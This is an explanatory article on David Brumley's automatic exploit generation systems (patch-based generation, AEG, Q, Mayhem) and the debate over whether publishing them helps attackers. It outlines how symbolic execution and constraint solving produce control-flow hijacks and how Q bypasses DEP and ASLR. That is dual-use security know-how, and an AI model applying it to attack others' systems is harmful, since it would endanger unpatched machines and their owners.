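# The dual-use debate over David Brumley's automatic exploit generation research

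## What the systems did and what was made public

Automatic exploit generation is the use of software to find a security flaw in a program and produce a working attack on it. David Brumley, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, built several of the earliest such systems with his co-authors. The first worked from software patches, and was followed by AEG and Q in 2011 and Mayhem in 2012. In August 2016, a version of Mayhem won a contest in which machines attacked and patched software without human help. The papers set off an argument over whether building and publishing such systems helps attackers more than defenders, and some working exploit writers replied that the threat was overstated. Much of the disagreement depends on which programs the systems broke, how much help they had, and what outsiders could obtain.

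A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker can use to break a program's security. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities and only crash a program or garble its output. An exploit is an input, such as a file or a network message, that uses a vulnerability to make the program do what the attacker wants. Brumley's group worked mostly on control-flow hijacks, which are exploits that make a program run instructions the attacker chooses. The usual proof of success is a shell, a command prompt that lets the attacker do whatever the hijacked program had permission to do.

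A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, or an exploit for one. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch but remains on machines that nobody has updated.

### One search, two conditions

The common idea is to treat exploit writing as a problem in logic. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, in *AEG* (2011), define an exploit as any input ε that satisfies

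Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

where ∧ means "and". Π_bug is true when the input drives the program into an unsafe act, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Π_exploit is true when the attacker's instructions then sit intact in memory and the processor is about to run them. Many inputs meet the first condition and not the second. If a programmer copies 12 bytes into a space of 10, that is a bug, but compilers commonly round the space up to 16 bytes and the overflow hits nothing.

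*Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), the group's plainest account of the method, appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It works through a buffer overflow in a small Linux utility. The utility reserves 108 bytes for a name and copies in whatever the user supplies without checking its length. The next 28 bytes hold other working data, and the 4 bytes after that hold the return address, where the program resumes when the current function ends. A 140-byte name overwrites everything up to and including the return address, so when the function ends, the processor jumps to the address given by the last 4 bytes of the name.

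To find such a name automatically, the tool uses symbolic execution, which runs the program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs. At each branch, the tool records what the unknown bytes must be for the program to go that way, so a complete path through the program becomes a list of conditions. Here the list requires that the user picked the option leading to the faulty copy, and that none of the 140 bytes is zero, because copying stops at a zero. The tool then adds the attacker's conditions. The bytes that overwrite the return address must equal the address of the attacker's instructions, and the instructions must be at that address. A constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, then either returns suitable bytes, which are the exploit, or reports that there are none.

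The search is difficult because each new branch can double the number of paths through a program, and loops make the number infinite. Avgerinos and colleagues narrowed the search with a quick preliminary analysis that works out how long an input has to be to overflow anything, so the tool can ignore shorter ones. They also had the tool search further along any path that already contained a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who made one mistake is likely to have made another nearby.

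### Exploits from patches, 2008

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, described the earliest system, which used a program's patch to find exploits for the unpatched version. A maintainer often fixes a vulnerability by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs, and comparing the two versions shows where the check was added. The researchers reasoned that an input that fails the new check probably exploits the old version. Their tool listed the added checks with an off-the-shelf comparison program, built a formula for the inputs that would reach a check and fail it, and passed the formula to a solver. They then tested the solver's answer against the unpatched program.

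Their example is a program that adds 2 to an even number, or 3 to an odd one, and reserves that much memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum wraps around to nearly zero for the largest inputs, so the program reserves far too little. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the input, and only three of about four billion inputs fail that check. Random testing would be unlikely to hit any of them, but the solver can work them out from the patch.

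Brumley and colleagues tried the method on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, usually within minutes and at best in under 30 seconds. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five. But they used "exploit" broadly, for any input that violates a stated safety rule. One exploit froze the machine and another exposed protected files on a web server. The other three only caused crashes at first. The researchers got hijacks from them by launching them repeatedly until the program's memory happened to be arranged as the attack required. Brumley's group later wrote in the Mayhem paper that the 2008 method had not generated control-flow hijacks automatically.

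The method also depended on how the patch fixed the flaw. A patch that only enlarges the buffer adds no check for the tool to target. Because the tool starts from a patch, it produces attacks on machines that have not yet installed that patch.

### AEG and Q, 2011

AEG did not need a patch. It searched a program's source code for bugs, ran the compiled program on an input that triggered a bug to learn how memory was laid out, solved for an exploit, and ran the exploit to confirm that it opened a shell. Avgerinos and colleagues report 16 exploits in 14 open-source projects, which took 114.6 seconds each on average and a little over 21 minutes at most. Ten needed no extra information from the user. For five others, the user had to tell AEG how the input should begin, for example that a mail program expects an address with an "@" in it. The last needed the outline of a complete web request.

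These figures are not a success rate, because the group took the 14 programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities and so knew beforehand that there were bugs to find. Fourteen of the 16 exploits were local, which means the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine or get a user there to do so. Two of the 16 were zero-days, in the programs expect and htget. Both worked through environment variables, which are settings passed to a program from a user's session. Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that most attacks of this sort are "not terribly exciting", but it mattered to them that the system had found and exploited the bugs unaided.

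AEG handled two families of bugs on Linux but did not address the two defenses that operating systems had by then adopted against hijacks. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops injected data from running as code. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) shuffles where code and data sit in memory, so the attacker no longer knows which address to write. Either would normally defeat the simple attack on the 140-byte name.

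*Q* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011), presented six months later, addressed only that gap. It does exploit hardening, which means rewriting an exploit that works on an undefended system so that it also works against DEP and ASLR. To get around DEP, it used a known technique that strings together short fragments of code already in the program instead of injecting new code. ASLR should prevent this by hiding where the fragments are, but in 2011 the common operating systems left some code in fixed places for speed and compatibility. Linux usually did not move the main body of a program, and Windows moved it only if the developer had opted in.

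Earlier researchers had needed large libraries to find enough fragments. Q needed very little code because it identified what each fragment did by its effect rather than its appearance, and could build missing operations from others. Schwartz and colleagues ran it on all 1,298 programs in the main program directory of one author's Linux machine, then discarded the results for the 66 that ASLR fully covered. Q could build a payload for 80% of the remaining programs larger than 20KB.

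That percentage covers only payloads, the part of an exploit that acts once the attacker has control. Q does not find a way to gain that control. Schwartz and colleagues produced nine complete attacks by using Q to harden public exploits, five for Windows programs and four for Linux ones. They note that Q sometimes reported failure, but do not say how many attempts they made.

### Mayhem, 2012

Mayhem removed the need for source code, so it could be used on commercial software and other programs distributed only as executables. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues demonstrated 29 exploitable vulnerabilities, 22 in Linux programs and seven in Windows programs. Two were zero-days. Mayhem took from 2 seconds to almost four hours to produce a first working exploit.

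The researchers gave Mayhem much more help with some programs than with others. For 14, they specified only the length of the input. For ten, including six of the seven on Windows, they supplied an input that already crashed the program, so Mayhem only had to turn the crash into a hijack. When they shortened such inputs, removing a single character sometimes made Mayhem miss the bug within the time limit. Mayhem did not try to bypass DEP or ASLR either. Cha and colleagues noted that its output could be fed directly into Q, forming a complete chain from executable program to hardened exploit, but they did not try this.

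A test on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, gives a better idea of ordinary software because nobody had chosen the programs for their known flaws. In June 2012 the group fed crude, oversized inputs to the 1,168 programs in one standard directory. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, this took 13 minutes and exposed 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. The researchers checked each bug by hand and also gave it to Mayhem. Five of the 52 allowed a control-flow hijack, and Mayhem wrote exploits for four of them, in 0.5, 8, 12 and 28 seconds. It failed on the fifth because of one unnecessary condition that the solver could not handle; with the condition deleted, the exploit took less than five seconds. Mayhem's contribution in this test was to identify most of the exploitable bugs among those that cruder methods had already found.

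In June 2013 the Mayhem Team told Debian's developers, in *Reporting 1.2K crashes*, that it had run Mayhem on almost all of the distribution's roughly 23,000 executables and had produced thousands of crashes. Rebert (2013), in *Re: 1.2k bug reports for Debian*, confirmed that most had no security implications and said that the run had not covered network input. By the time of the 2014 article, a project to check Debian's programs had found more than 13,000 bugs, of which more than 150, or a little over 1%, were exploitable.

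According to the same article, as of February 2013 the systems could in practice handle programs only up to about the size of common Linux utilities. The bugs in large applications such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader were too deep for them to reach.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. More than 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, and seven reached the final. Each team's machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, prove them by attacking its opponents, and repair its own copies, with no human involved. Mayhem won the $2 million prize for ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company led by Brumley and staffed largely by former Carnegie Mellon students. DARPA (2016) also announced that Mayhem would compete against human teams at the DEF CON hacker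 conference, the first machine invited to do so.

The setting was artificial. *Communications of the ACM* reported that the machines worked on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA provided for the contest. Mike Walker, who ran the program for DARPA, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* that the bugs were impressive but less complex than real ones, and that the prototypes needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard a working network.

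### What outsiders could obtain

The group kept its tools private but published its ideas in full. All four papers gave the logic, the algorithms and the names of the affected programs. There is no public record of the group releasing the generator or the exploits from the 2008 work, though the paper describes in prose what each exploit did.

For AEG, the conference page of Avgerinos and colleagues offers the paper and slides, and the researchers posted a video demonstration. The project's own web page, whose text the forum user ionut97 preserved in *AEG*, links to the paper, the video and a short talk but to no code. The page also includes the warning "Don't take this to mean we believe it's a solved problem." Schwartz and colleagues' page for Q offers the paper, slides, video, audio and an update note, whose contents the page does not describe. Neither that page nor the USENIX conference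 page for Q has any code or any of the nine hardened exploits.

The AEG and Mayhem papers each print one finished exploit for a vulnerability that was already public. The 2014 article prints a third, on the grounds that the utility it targets is not normally exposed to attackers, so disclosure "would do little damage". Cha and colleagues state that they reported the two zero-days Mayhem found to the developers. The AEG paper names the two programs in which AEG found zero-days, with version numbers, but its account of them does not mention a report to the developers.

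Mayhem's code stayed closed, which some Debian developers disliked. Rebert told them that the team might offer Mayhem as a web service, and Wise (2013), in *Re: Reporting 1.2K crashes*, replied that it was a shame the project would not open the code. In *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs*, on the Linux news site LWN, Edge (2013) objected that public money had paid for the work and guessed that the university and the developers meant to sell it. He also thought the paper might be detailed enough for others to rebuild the technique. Carnegie Mellon had already applied for a patent, and the application, *Automated Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Brumley and Cha, 2012), added another public description of the method. Keeping the code closed therefore protected a possible product at least as clearly as it protected computer security.

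The team took more care over the Debian crashes, sending reports to the maintainers before making them public. Each report contained diagnostic files and an input that reproduced the crash. Rebert first proposed a week's notice, but Rebert (2013), *Bug report on opensm*, gave that package's maintainers two weeks. However, the list of affected packages and one sample report were public from the first day, and Edge noticed that some maintainers' addresses were open mailing lists, so anyone could read the reports sent to them.

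DARPA, by contrast, made a public recording of its contest one of the program's aims. An archive at MIT Lincoln Laboratory now hosts material from the final. This was less risky than publishing attacks on Debian would have been, because the contest software ran on an operating system built for the event.

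## Warnings about attackers, and the reply that the threat was overstated

On August 4, 2016, the day of the Cyber Grand Challenge final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published the fullest warning about where automatic exploit generation could lead, written by Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula. By then, professional exploit writers had been arguing for eight years that such warnings were exaggerated. The two sides mostly had different targets in mind. EFF worried about cheap connected devices that nobody can patch, while the exploit writers were thinking of browsers and up-to-date operating systems, which are much harder to attack.

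### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning

Cardozo and colleagues began with the case for the research. Attackers have usually had the advantage, because they need only one vulnerability while a defender has to find them all. Machines that scan every exposed program and help patch it could even the odds. They thought the contest was, in principle, only a small step beyond the automated testing that Google and Microsoft already did.

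They worried that the same kind of tool can also write and launch exploits. They imagined a modern version of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in 1988. An ordinary worm relies on a few fixed flaws and stops spreading once people patch them, but one with an exploit generator could look for new zero-days as it spread. They thought somebody might even create such a worm by accident.

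The obvious defense is a machine that writes patches just as quickly, but many devices cannot receive them. Some store their software on a chip that can be changed only through a physical connection. Others could in theory accept remote updates, but the manufacturer never set up a way to send them, or stopped when it was no longer profitable. EFF also considered filtering out attacks on the network before they reach such devices. The filter would have to read the traffic, so the traffic must either be unencrypted or pass through a machine that decrypts it, and both create security problems.

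Automation would also change which devices are worth attacking. EFF's example was an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat. Breaking into it by hand might take days or weeks and yield only a few machines of little use, so a capable attacker leaves it alone. With a tool that finds and exploits flaws in whatever software it encounters, the same attacker could go after every connected device that uses a particular type of processor. By 2016, connected devices included gas pumps, traffic lights, dolls and kettles.

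EFF said it "certainly wouldn't ask DARPA or any other research group to stop innovating", and it doubted that anyone could stop the work, since plenty of others were able to do it. It wanted researchers to ask how hard it would be for someone with the source code to turn a patching tool into an attacking one, and whether the tool only identifies inputs that crash a program or also exploits the bug. It also wanted them to consider what systems the tool targets, how common those systems are, and whether their owners can patch them easily. Finally, they were to ask what the worst outcome would be if the code leaked to a hostile state or to ransomware writers, or if the tool itself escaped onto the internet. EFF did not apply these questions to any particular system. Brumley's tools would have done badly on the one about exploiting bugs, because they were built to produce working exploits.

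The precautions would depend on the answers, as they do in biology, where some work needs only a mask and gloves and some needs a sealed chamber. Security researchers might encrypt their disks or, in the riskiest cases, work only on computers with no network connection. EFF thought the contest tools probably needed no extra precautions, because anyone who wanted to use them outside DARPA's special operating system would have to modify them heavily. It worried more about later contests that might use everyday software. It proposed an online meeting to draw up safety guidelines and reassure the public that the field was not "proceeding blindly forward". The model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists worked out guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

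### Press coverage in 2016

Morris (2016), in *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*, covered the post for the business magazine Fortune three days later. The headline was stronger than EFF's own statement that the contest "could have been a little dangerous". The article quoted that phrase and fairly described the arguments about unpatchable and rarely attacked devices. But Morris also wrote of "an epidemic of industrial-scale hacks", a phrase EFF had not used, and left out EFF's refusal to ask for a ban and its judgment that the contest tools posed little danger as they stood. A reader of Fortune could easily have concluded that EFF considered Mayhem itself a threat.

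*'Mayhem' Wins $2M In DARPA's AI Hacking Contest, Draws EFF Scrutiny*, on the technology site Slashdot, kept closer to the original. It quoted EFF's mixed verdict in full, along with Eckersley's question about whether such research needs a safety protocol. One reader asked what good a protocol would do "against people who follow no rules". EFF had partly conceded this by saying that others could do the same work.

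Slashdot also mentioned that the contest programs ran on supercomputers, which is a problem for the worm EFF imagined. The worm would have to run an exploit generator on the small devices it infected or keep contacting a large computer that ran one, and EFF discussed neither option. The thermostat argument does not have this problem, because the attacker can do the computing elsewhere and send out only the finished exploit.

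*Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, made a similar argument about ordinary company networks. Brookings called the contest technology a "force multiplier" for attackers and thought it would help defenders less. A company's security staff usually cannot alter a vendor's program, so even if a machine finds a flaw, they must wait for the vendor's patch and then for a weekly or monthly slot to install it. Some companies forbid even routine network scans because a scan might crash an old server. But Brookings also doubted that the contest changed much. Attackers had used automated bug-finding tools for years, and anyone who remembered the worms of the 1990s and early 2000s "may wonder about the fuss".

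The contest brought the subject to a wider public. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* lists reports by CNET, Computerworld and the Christian Science Monitor, among others. Before that, the argument had mostly stayed within the field. The trade press covered the 2008 paper, but the dispute over AEG in 2010 took place on a blog and a mailing list. Q and Mayhem seem to have attracted little or no news coverage when the group presented them in 2011 and 2012.

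### "The sky is not falling", 2008

The first warnings in 2008 came from Brumley's own group. In their paper on generating exploits from patches, the researchers noted that Windows Update distributed patches over a long period, so attackers who received a patch early could use it against the many machines still waiting. They concluded that Microsoft should redesign the system. In the abstract, which the news site CGISecurity (2008) reprinted, they admitted that their methods might not work in every case. They argued that defenders should still treat the threat as practical, because a basic rule of security is to "conservatively estimate the capabilities of attackers", which means assuming they can do more rather than less.

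Others passed on the warning. In *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, a post on his widely read security blog, Schneier (2008) repeated the researchers' claim that a worm built this way could compromise every vulnerable machine before most owners had heard of the patch. In *The Patch Window is Gone*, written for the SANS Institute's attack-tracking Internet Storm Center, Bambenek (2008) imagined an attacker turning each monthly patch into an exploit within minutes and infecting machines before their automatic 3 a.m. updates. He said this would require improving the method, which so far mostly produced crashes.

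Some of the trade press mistakenly attributed the research to hackers. The Register's *Shrinking patch windows hit by automated attacks* (2008) reported that "hackers have now begun" to automate the work, and CRN headlined its article *Hackers Develop Automated Exploits*, though both articles went on to explain that these were university researchers. On the technology site HEXUS, Bicheno (2008) wrote in *Security patches advertise vulnerabilities* that the method "may have given mal-doers the edge". Bambenek told CRN that he expected criminals to automate with or without the study, because they were "thinking through these problems just as much as we are".

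Specialists who already took patches apart by hand were less worried. In *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008), Halvar Flake admired the work but wrote that "the sky isn't falling". He mainly objected to calling the results exploits. An input that triggers a flaw may only crash the program, and turning that crash into control of the machine is often slow and difficult, especially against DEP and ASLR. He also thought the method worked only on very simple flaws. A patch may show that some value must not exceed a limit, but if the program calculates that value indirectly from earlier events, the tool cannot find an input that makes it too large.

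Joe Buck, a reader of Schneier's blog, gave an example of the problem with the word "exploit". Suppose a patch to a music program reduces the number of copies allowed of a song from four to three. The tool would report a request for four copies as an exploit, although the request harms no one's computer.

The consultancy Errata Security made a related point by listing the work involved. According to Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), someone who starts from a patch has to

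- find what changed in the program;
- work out which inputs to the changed function would trigger the new check;
- build a network message or file that gets the program to that function;
- turn the failure into control of the program;
- adapt the exploit to different versions of the target.

Errata Security thought the paper automated only the search for inputs that trigger the check, a step that rarely took a person more than a couple of minutes. In its experience, getting the program to the right function was the hardest part, and gaining control could take days.

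Both critics somewhat understated what the paper achieved. Flake's own summary describes formulas that start from the program's input, which covers some of the work of reaching the right function. Flake also went too far in saying that the results could only crash a process, since four of the five exploits eventually did more. But the critics were right that the paper did not show that a machine could turn an arbitrary patch into a reliable attack.

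Errata Security did not think unpatched machines were safe, either. It told readers that the paper was no reason to be more scared, but that "you should already be very scared". It wrote that companies and criminal groups regularly reverse-engineered patches by hand, and that somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of any major patch. Errata Security reverse-engineered patches itself a couple of times a month.

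The security researcher Gunter Ollmann doubted that criminals would find automation worth paying for. In *So say we all* (2008), he reported that exploits fetched high prices within hours of a patch and almost nothing a day or two later, so a reliable tool would be valuable. But he argued that building and maintaining one would take skilled people, who could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. The Internet Storm Center had announced the end of the patch window in April, but by May 7 it also offered reassurance. In *More on automated exploit generation*, published by the Center, Clausing (2008) wrote that the result was significant but the hype was "over the top", and referred readers to Flake.

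### The critique of AEG, 2010

AEG provoked a more hostile reaction, largely because of two sentences in the paper's introduction. Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that practical automatic exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". They added that people had believed untrained attackers would find it relatively difficult to discover new vulnerabilities and create zero-day exploits, and that their research showed "this assumption is unfounded". The paper was online by December 2010, two months before the group presented it.

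Sean Heelan worked at Immunity, a security company that taught exploit writing, and had built his own automatic exploit generator for a master's thesis in 2009. In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit* (2010), he argued that AEG helped neither beginners nor skilled attackers. The bugs it exploited were "low hanging", the sort that amateurs regularly found with crude random testing and exploited from a recipe. He had seen people who had never used a debugger write exploits of this quality after a couple of days in Immunity's most basic class. Installing AEG and getting it to work would take about as much training. Skilled attackers cared about bugs that AEG could not handle, such as those in the Firefox browser. Heelan thought his own system needed at least two more years of work, and that even then it would assist skilled exploit writers rather than replace them.

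Heelan also asked who had supposedly believed that zero-days were beyond the ability of untrained attackers. Avgerinos and colleagues cited nobody for this, and they did not test AEG on untrained users. Heelan was clearly right on this point. The experiments showed what the program could do when its developers ran it, so the claim about attackers was a guess.

Heelan's technical objections concerned the heap, which is memory that a program requests while it runs. Avgerinos and colleagues had called support for heap overflows "a straight-forward extension". Heelan replied that an attacker must first discover ways to make the program rearrange its heap, a step that is difficult to automate and that the paper ignored. The heap also undermined one of AEG's existing techniques. Some overflows run past the return address and overwrite data that the program needs before the function ends, so the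 program crashes before the attack can work. AEG dealt with this by recording the original values in a trial run and writing them back. But some of those values are heap addresses, which can change between runs, so the recorded addresses will often be wrong.

Dave Aitel, Immunity's founder, also criticized AEG on Dailydave, a mailing list for exploit writers that Immunity hosted. Aitel (2010), in *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, compared AEG's achievement to defeating Caesar ciphers, a very simple kind of code, and to inventing guns that can shoot only dodos. He called the paper's introduction "pure media trolling" and admitted that he trolled the media too, but said that he was in sales.

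Aitel also mocked the age of the programs. He said that one zero-day was in an older version of expect and the other in a 2003 version of iwconfig, a wireless networking utility. The second was actually in htget, according to the abstract he pasted into the same message. The iwconfig bug was the paper's worked example and had been on a public list since 2003. His complaint about age is still valid. Ten of the 16 exploits have advisory numbers that include a year, ranging from 2001 to 2007.

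Charles Miller, another exploit writer, replied in *Re: Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review* (2010) that AEG could not handle heap overflows, ASLR, DEP, programs without source code, or stack canaries, which are values placed near the return address so that a program can detect an overflow. With these restrictions, he found it hard to see any practical impact. Avgerinos and colleagues had already stated most of these limits, so Miller was mainly objecting to the conclusions they drew despite them.

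Others on the list were milder. Julien Vanegue, who described himself as neither fully academic nor fully practical, called the paper "high quality formal research". He thought the group had overestimated its impact because it was "under-educated in the area of exploitation", but did not believe it had meant to fool anyone. He asked whether the industry's best experts could have produced such formal work and suspected their attempt would be just as clumsy.

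Miles Fidelman pointed out that AEG had found exploitable holes in commonly used packages, and thought developers could run something like it on new code. He also raised a risk that Heelan, Aitel and Miller had not discussed. AEG needed source code, so publishing code might also help attackers' tools, even though people often defend open-source software by saying that anyone can read the code and spot its flaws.

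The Carnegie Mellon group replied on its website that most of Heelan's post was about the introduction and that there was "no legitimate complaint about the research itself", as quoted by Aitel. The reply ignored the objections about the heap. The group invited Heelan to call or visit. Heelan wrote on December 16 that he had already emailed the group his technical points and that the only reply had asked for a phone call. He declined because he thought phone calls miss too much, and he heard nothing more. The published paper kept the disputed sentences about attackers and the claim that extending the work to heap overflows was straightforward.

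### The authors' reply in 2014

By 2014 the group had accepted some of the criticism. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, they wrote that heap overflows on modern operating systems pose "difficult challenges" and that the research was in its infancy and could not yet produce "weapons-grade exploits" for any program an attacker chose. They also noted that faster methods could affect what a nation's computer-warfare units could do.

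The article also answered a pessimistic 2012 paper about the method by Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles. Brumley's group agreed that the method had trouble with large programs and that nobody had used it to exploit certain important bugs, such as those where a program keeps using memory it has released. "We are more optimistic", they wrote, because the techniques had improved since eight years earlier, when they could analyze only a single call to another piece of software. While writing the article, they had run Mayhem on programs that attackers could realistically reach and found zero-days in several, including the media program ezstream and the network program latd. This partly answered the complaint that they attacked only unimportant targets.

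They kept a weaker version of the warning, writing that a cautious defender "must consider the possibility" that attackers have such tools. They had relied on the same rule in 2008, and it is easier to defend than their 2011 claim about untrained attackers. Heelan's evidence about AEG's limits does not refute the rule, because a government might have a better system than any that researchers have published. But defenders cannot use the rule to judge how likely this is, or whether they should worry about it more than about skilled people who already write exploits by hand.

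In *PhD Thesis*, a later post about his doctoral research, Heelan looked back at his 2009 system, which worked on the same principle as AEG. He still did not consider this approach a reasonable way to exploit real-world software in general, but he said it worked where there were few protections, such as on "IoT junk." EFF had worried about the same class of poorly protected Internet of Things (IoT) devices in 2016.

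## Brumley's reasons for building and publishing exploit generators

Brumley does not appear to have directly answered the charge that his research helps attackers. His reasons have to be pieced together from papers, talks and interviews with other purposes, such as presenting a result, describing his teaching or promoting a company. He came closest to an answer in 2014, when he and his co-authors wrote in *Automatic Exploit Generation* that they would focus on defensive uses but were "cognizant of the obvious offensive computing implications". He has said much more about why the tools are worth building than about why their workings should be public. Publication needs a separate argument, because a group can build and use a tool without revealing how it works.

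### Finding exploitable bugs before attackers do

Before he studied attacks, Brumley handled security incidents at Stanford University from 1998 to 2002, according to a speaker biography from the conference organizer AI Engineer. His basic argument appears in CPS-VO's *CAREER*, the summary of a National Science Foundation grant that ran from 2010 to 2016. An attacker needs only one exploitable bug, and bugs are plentiful. The public database for Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, listed more than 58,000 open bugs at the time. It therefore matters which of them an attacker can use, and the 2014 article concludes that the direct way to make computers safer is to find those bugs first.

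In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151*, Brumley also explained why he attacked programs instead of trying to prove them safe. He said that academics take comfort in proof, but the real world is messy and "what you really want to do is beat attackers". In Security Boulevard's *Decipher Security Podcast With ForAllSecure CEO David Brumley* (2020), he traced many but not all security problems to bugs, and said that his company did not deal with attackers who trick people.

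By 2018 Brumley was stressing scale. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), he pointed out that the Google and Apple stores released a new app every 13 seconds, far too many for people to check by hand. His group had run Mayhem on 37,391 Debian programs and found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each. Mayhem also generated 250 exploits that would open a shell, at $21 each. He compared these results with those of a hacker known as Loki, who had won $145,000 for three working exploits. The comparison is too favorable to Mayhem, because Loki broke into fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, which are much harder targets than most Debian programs.

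Brumley wanted anyone to be able to check software in this way, not only its developers. That would include attackers, and an exploit would cost them $21 too. Finding bugs first protects people only if the finder reports them and the maintainers fix them before somebody else runs a similar tool. This is a good reason to build the tool early and use it widely, but a poor reason to publish the method, because publication gives defenders less time to fix bugs before attackers have similar tools.

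### Showing developers what to fix first

Brumley argued most often that developers cannot fix every bug and need to know which ones are dangerous. The 2008 paper mentions in one sentence that software vendors could use the method to rank their repairs. By 2011 this had become a main selling point. Brumley asked which of Ubuntu's 53,000 bugs to fix first in *Automatically Identifying Exploitable Bugs*, a set of slides dated May 2011, and the abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar, Oct 24* contains almost the same question. A working exploit shows that the bug it uses is dangerous, so nobody can dismiss the bug as a harmless crash.

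A developer learns much less from a failure to produce an exploit. Brumley acknowledges in his slides that AEG may find no exploit for an exploitable bug. In the group's Debian test, Mayhem missed one exploitable bug, which a developer who trusted its results would have classed as harmless.

An exploitable bug is also not always urgent. Attackers cannot normally reach acpi_listen, the Linux utility in the 2014 article's worked example, yet a ranking based only on exploitability would have put its bug near the top. The group answered that a program out of reach on one system may be exposed on another. That is true, but it means someone who knows the particular system still has to do part of the ranking.

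Ranking bugs requires someone to try to generate an exploit, but not to publish the exploit or the method. The maintainer is the one who needs the proof, and a private report can provide it. The group worked much like this with Debian in 2013, when it sent crash reports to maintainers and kept Mayhem's code closed. Developers who want to rank their own bugs would need a tool, but they could buy one.

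### Writing filters before an attack

Brumley's third defensive use was to block attacks in network traffic. Security equipment can recognize a known attack by its signature, a description of the malicious input. Researchers had already built programs that write signatures from sample exploits, but defenders normally have to capture a real attack to get the samples. Avgerinos and colleagues suggested in 2011 that defenders could generate the samples themselves and have a filter ready before the first attack. In his slides from that May, Brumley called this getting "ahead of the attack curve".

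AEG could also produce many different exploits for the same bug, including 3,265 for the wireless utility iwconfig within an hour. This variety should help a filter's designer, because a filter based on one exploit may miss the others, but it would also help an attacker evade the filter. Avgerinos and colleagues proposed this defensive use but did not report building a filter from AEG's output in that paper. Such filters would be most valuable for bugs that nobody has patched yet, or for the unpatchable devices that worried EFF. As with ranking, defenders could generate the exploits and build the filters in private.

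### Military uses and sponsors

The May 2011 slides also list uses for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The first is "Offense: build better penetration testing tools". Penetration testing normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, though the same tools work without permission. The slides then list auditing software, filtering attacks and securing embedded systems.

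Earlier slides suggest why the military might want such tools. One quotes William J. Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, who warned that long-term trends in the supply of skilled people "do not bode well". The next, headed "Offense", compares the United States' share of the world's population (6%) with China's (22%). The following slide introduces automatic exploit generation. Brumley seems to have been arguing that machines could make up for a shortage of American hackers, a reason for building the tools that has little to do with fixing bugs.

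The 2014 article openly describes exploits as "a new type of ammunition" for governments developing computer-warfare capabilities. It lists the National Science Foundation, DARPA, and the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman among its funders. The National Science Foundation, the U.S. Army Research Office, and a South Korean ministry, among others, supported the 2008 work.

None of this shows that a sponsor chose the results or used the tools in an attack, and both papers state that the views are the authors' own. But some sponsors had reasons to want better attacks as well as better defenses. Some of the attackers the research might help work for the government that paid for it, which complicates the debate over whether it helps attackers.

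### The case for publishing

Brumley gave his clearest reason for publishing in the 2008 paper on generating exploits from patches. Brumley and colleagues argued that defenders should assume attackers are capable, so anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". They cited a study in which it took about 24 hours for 80% of the observed computers to check Windows Update for a new patch. Their own tool usually took a few minutes to generate an exploit from a patch. If Microsoft did not know that exploits could be generated this quickly, it had little reason to change how it sent out patches.

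They discussed three changes:

- Microsoft could disguise a patch by altering so much of the program that the important change is hard to find. This might slow the program down, and a better comparison tool might see through it.
- It could send out patches in encrypted form and broadcast a short key later, so that everyone could read and install them at once. The fix would arrive later, and computers that were offline would miss the key.
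- It could have users' computers pass patches to one another, which might reach everyone at about the same time. The researchers were not sure that this would be fast enough.

Brumley was still presenting the problem three years later, in the slides for *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (Brumley, 2011). In them, a villain called "Evil David" attacks people still waiting for a patch. Brumley describes preventing patches from helping attackers as a new research problem and repeats the first two proposals.

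A private demonstration that an exploit can follow a patch within minutes could have shown Microsoft the value of encrypted patches or faster delivery without revealing how the attack worked. But nobody can judge how well a patch is disguised without knowing what the attacker's tool looks for.

A better argument for publishing the method, which Brumley does not seem to have made, is that publication let other people check his claims. Halvar Flake and Errata Security could say which parts of exploit writing the 2008 tool left undone because the paper explained what the tool did. If the group had announced only that it could produce exploits in under 30 seconds, defenders could not have judged how serious the threat was.

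The AEG paper makes a weaker version of this argument. Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that understanding attackers' capabilities "informs what defenses are appropriate", but they did not identify any defense that should change, and the standard defenses of the time would normally have stopped AEG's exploits. The group's work on Q was more useful because it showed that leaving even a little code in a fixed place could defeat ASLR. Operating-system makers could act on that finding, but perhaps not quickly. According to the 2014 article, Linux programs often still had the same weakness in January 2013, 17 months after the group presented Q.

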